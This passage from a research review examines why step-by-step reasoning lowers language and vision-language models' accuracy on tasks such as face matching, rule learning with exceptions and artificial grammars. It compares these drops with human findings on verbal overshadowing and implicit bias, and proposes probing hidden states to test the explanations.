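| Limits of working memory | Early items become unreadable as the list grows | No | Does not carry over |
| Interference with practised skill | A correct answer fades as the model spells out the steps, but only on tasks it has mastered | No | Unknown |

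### Loss of detail when something is put into words

The face task seems to test this mechanism. Each model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates, who all matched in race, sex, age group, eye colour and hair. A model that relied on a description of those traits would do badly, because the description would fit all five.

If that were the reason for the drop, reasoning should do less harm when the candidates have different descriptions. Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 sets of faces, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% when it answered directly to 32% when it reasoned first, more than twice the drop on the look-alike faces. Even 61% is surprisingly low for faces that could differ in age, race or hair. GPT-4o may often have recognised the person but mixed up the positions of the images.

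To rule out that explanation, the researchers also showed GPT-4o two faces at a time and asked whether they were the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, but with only 100 pairs this is weak evidence.

Vision-language models may not have much visual detail to lose when they describe an image in words. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models matched shapes almost as well from their own written descriptions as from the images. This may not hold for faces, which are harder to describe.

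Words also seem unable to remove visual detail from the hidden states. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) instructed models to answer as a person with blurred vision. The instruction did not affect recognition in any of 14 models, and in Qwen3-VL-8B the hidden states kept the image information. Blurring the photos themselves lowered every model's accuracy. The instruction is only an indirect test, because being told about poor eyesight is different from describing a face.

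A description might instead compete with the image. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six models images and text that disagreed. The models relied less on the less reliable source, but not by enough, and many answers copied the text. A model's description of a face could influence its answer in the same way.

Models can also fail to use visual information when there is no misleading text. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the evidence for the correct answer was readable from intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. A model that picks the wrong face may therefore still have the detail it needed. It is unknown whether describing the face makes the model less likely to use that detail.

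### Search for simple rules

People and models are most alike in how they learn rules with exceptions. Models had to learn which of ten vehicles belonged to class A and which to class B, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as whether a vehicle was suited to a cold or a warm climate, matched the class 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could classify them all correctly by memorizing each plate's class.

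When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually classified every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. After the first round, the correct class of every vehicle was in the conversation, so the model only needed to look it up. With reasoning, GPT-4o did better in the first round, when all the vehicles were new and the climate rule was a good guess. It then stayed at about eight out of ten, the share of vehicles that fit the rule, through round 15. People who explained the categories made the same kind of mistake.

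When the researchers replaced the plate with a 0 or 1 that indicated the class, GPT-4o with reasoning still failed to get a perfect round within seven attempts in 29 of 30 trials. But when the prompt told the model to focus on the plate and check whether it had seen that plate before, it got everything right in the second round of all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. The model could therefore do the task while reasoning, but without those instructions it wrote about the wrong feature.

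Instructions helped less with artificial grammars. When told to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, GPT-4o scored 68.4%, still far below its accuracy when answering directly. Simpler grammars didn't remove the harm either. With four nodes in the hidden network instead of six, reasoning lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 66.5%. With three nodes, the task was easy enough that the model made no errors with or without reasoning.

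In Jin and colleagues' games, between 10% and 29% of the reasoning models' failures came from generalising too broadly from a few examples. Another 40% to 61% came from doing arithmetic on things like card suits and chess pieces. Models' searches for rules therefore go wrong in ways that the human experiments don't suggest. The reasoning models did better than the others in most games when they were given worked examples, a limit of 1,000 tokens, and a template that made them propose and check rules.

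The search for simple rules carries over to at least the models tested, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' findings on wrong written rules. It appears to be a tendency that prompts can change rather than a fixed limit. Reasoning can also help a model use patterns it has learned but not stated. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models encoded the structure of their examples in their hidden states but had trouble applying it, and reasoning partly overcame this.

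### A shift in processing, and why losing an association can be an improvement

Describing one face can make people worse at recognising others. The equivalent test for a model would be to have it describe one face and then match an unrelated one, but Liu and colleagues didn't include this condition. The recitations that Zheng and colleagues tested can't show whether models have the same effect, because they also put distance between the examples and the answer.

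A broader version of the idea is that reasoning moves a model away from associations it has absorbed from statistics and towards principles it can state. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with stereotypes. A model received a list of words, half about careers and half about family, and had to attach either a man's or a woman's name to each. The bias score is:

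share of career words given the man's name + share of family words given the woman's name − 1

A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means every choice went against it. If five of seven career words go to Ben and six of seven family words go to Julia, the score is 0.57. The researchers ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

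| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed more than two-thirds of the measured bias in Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI comparison showed a similar drop, but it involved two different models. Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

The reasoning improved Claude's answers by the standard of treating groups equally, though it would have made them less accurate if the task had been to identify which words tend to occur together in the training text. A weakened association therefore counts as the loss of a correct answer only if some independent standard makes the original answer correct. Grammar and face matching have such a standard, but the standard here is a value, equal treatment.

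Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near negative or positive words respectively. Reasoning didn't significantly change these associations in any model. This counts against the idea that reasoning generally moves models away from the statistical associations they have learned, although the second test was much smaller, with 200 runs per condition instead of 3,000. The researchers suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers emphasised in training. They also concede that the models may score lower only on this task and remain biased in other ways.

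### Overweighting of reasons that are easy to state

None of the six tasks tests this mechanism well. The apartment task comes closest, and the two Claude models chose better with reasoning. But GPT-4o had rated each statement about an apartment for its appeal to an average tenant, and the best apartment was the one with the highest average rating. This scoring favours a model that lists the features and adds them up. It can't show whether reasoning disrupts a good overall impression, as giving reasons seems to do in people.

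The grade predictions that Gema and colleagues studied are a better parallel, because a predicted grade, unlike a preference for a jam, can be wrong. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on the best predictor and more on other plausible ones. The effect may depend on the model having little information, since giving it example students nearly removed the effect.

Gong and colleagues found a related pattern when models answered questions about what other people think. The models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification for one of them instead of working out the answer. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option. This resembles the way people find reasons for a choice, but it concerns which answer a model defends rather than how it weighs the evidence.

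The mechanism carries over in part. Models can give plausible reasons too much weight, but there is no good evidence that they generally do.

### Limits of working memory

In the original apartment experiment, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each. The models had access to all 320 statements throughout, 80 for each of four apartments, and their reasoning mostly consisted of adding up the pros and cons. The limit that brief viewing puts on people therefore doesn't carry over to a model that can read the whole list. The models' results may also differ from the early human results because there was no real effect to reproduce, as the large replication suggests.

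A system that summarises or discards old text could have a problem closer to the human one, as the researchers' suggestion about an agent with a separate memory implies. Nobody has tested this on the apartment task.

### Interference with practised skill

Skilled golfers play worse when they pay attention to their movements, but novices play better. Only one of the six tasks, the tilted cups, involves movement. Models have no experience of pouring water and did barely better than guessing on this task, so they had no skill for reasoning to disrupt.

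Reading is a better candidate, because language models have had a lot of practice at it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models with and without thinking on sentences that people find hard. Thinking lowered accuracy more often on garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong structure, than on other kinds. But practised reading goes wrong on these sentences, so attending to each step should help. In two model families, thinking hurt the weaker models and helped the stronger ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in golfers.

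A fair test would vary how much a model has practised a task and compare the effect of reasoning at each level of practice. Without such a test, it remains unknown whether reasoning interferes with practised skill.

### Probing for the correct answer on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues measured only the models' answers. They showed that models that answered correctly when asked directly did worse in separate runs with reasoning. The missing experiment is to look for the correct answer inside the runs with reasoning, before, during and after the reasoning.

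It needs an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off and which still shows the drop in accuracy. Such a model may be hard to find. GPT-4o showed the largest drop, but its hidden states aren't public, and the best open model on the grammar task scored only 65.9% when answering directly.

The vehicle task is the best place to start, because the climate rule and the correct answer disagree on the exceptions. A probe that had learned only the rule would get every exception wrong. Researchers could train a probe on some lists of vehicles and test it on the exceptions in others, using hidden states from three points:

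- the last token of the question, before any reasoning
- the end of each sentence of the reasoning
- the last token before the final answer

At each point, they would also estimate F and C, the chances that a forced answer and a continuation are correct.

For grammars, they would train the probe on some networks and test it on others. A model can probably pick up enough structure from the examples to make this worthwhile. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model was given words from a walk on a hidden four-by-four grid and recovered which places were neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never followed each other. The probe would have to beat a simple count of letter pairs missing from the examples, because changing one letter often creates a pair that the examples don't contain.

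For faces, researchers would train separate probes on the model's hidden states at the images and at the text, as *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) did for diagrams. If the probes could still identify the matching face at the images but did so less accurately at the later text, the description would have displaced the face from the states that produce the answer.

The readings would distinguish between several explanations of the drop. If the probe found the correct answer before the reasoning and F was well above C, the reasoning would be making the model lose an answer it could have given. If the probe found nothing and F was near chance, asking for reasoning would have changed how the model approached the question from the start, leaving no correct answer in that run to overwrite. A third possibility is that the probe still finds the correct answer just before the model gives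 a wrong one.

When a model's reasoning states a wrong rule, researchers could delete the sentence that states it and let the model answer again. As a control, they would delete a neutral sentence of the same length instead. If only the first deletion restored the correct answer, the written rule would have kept the model from using knowledge it still represented.
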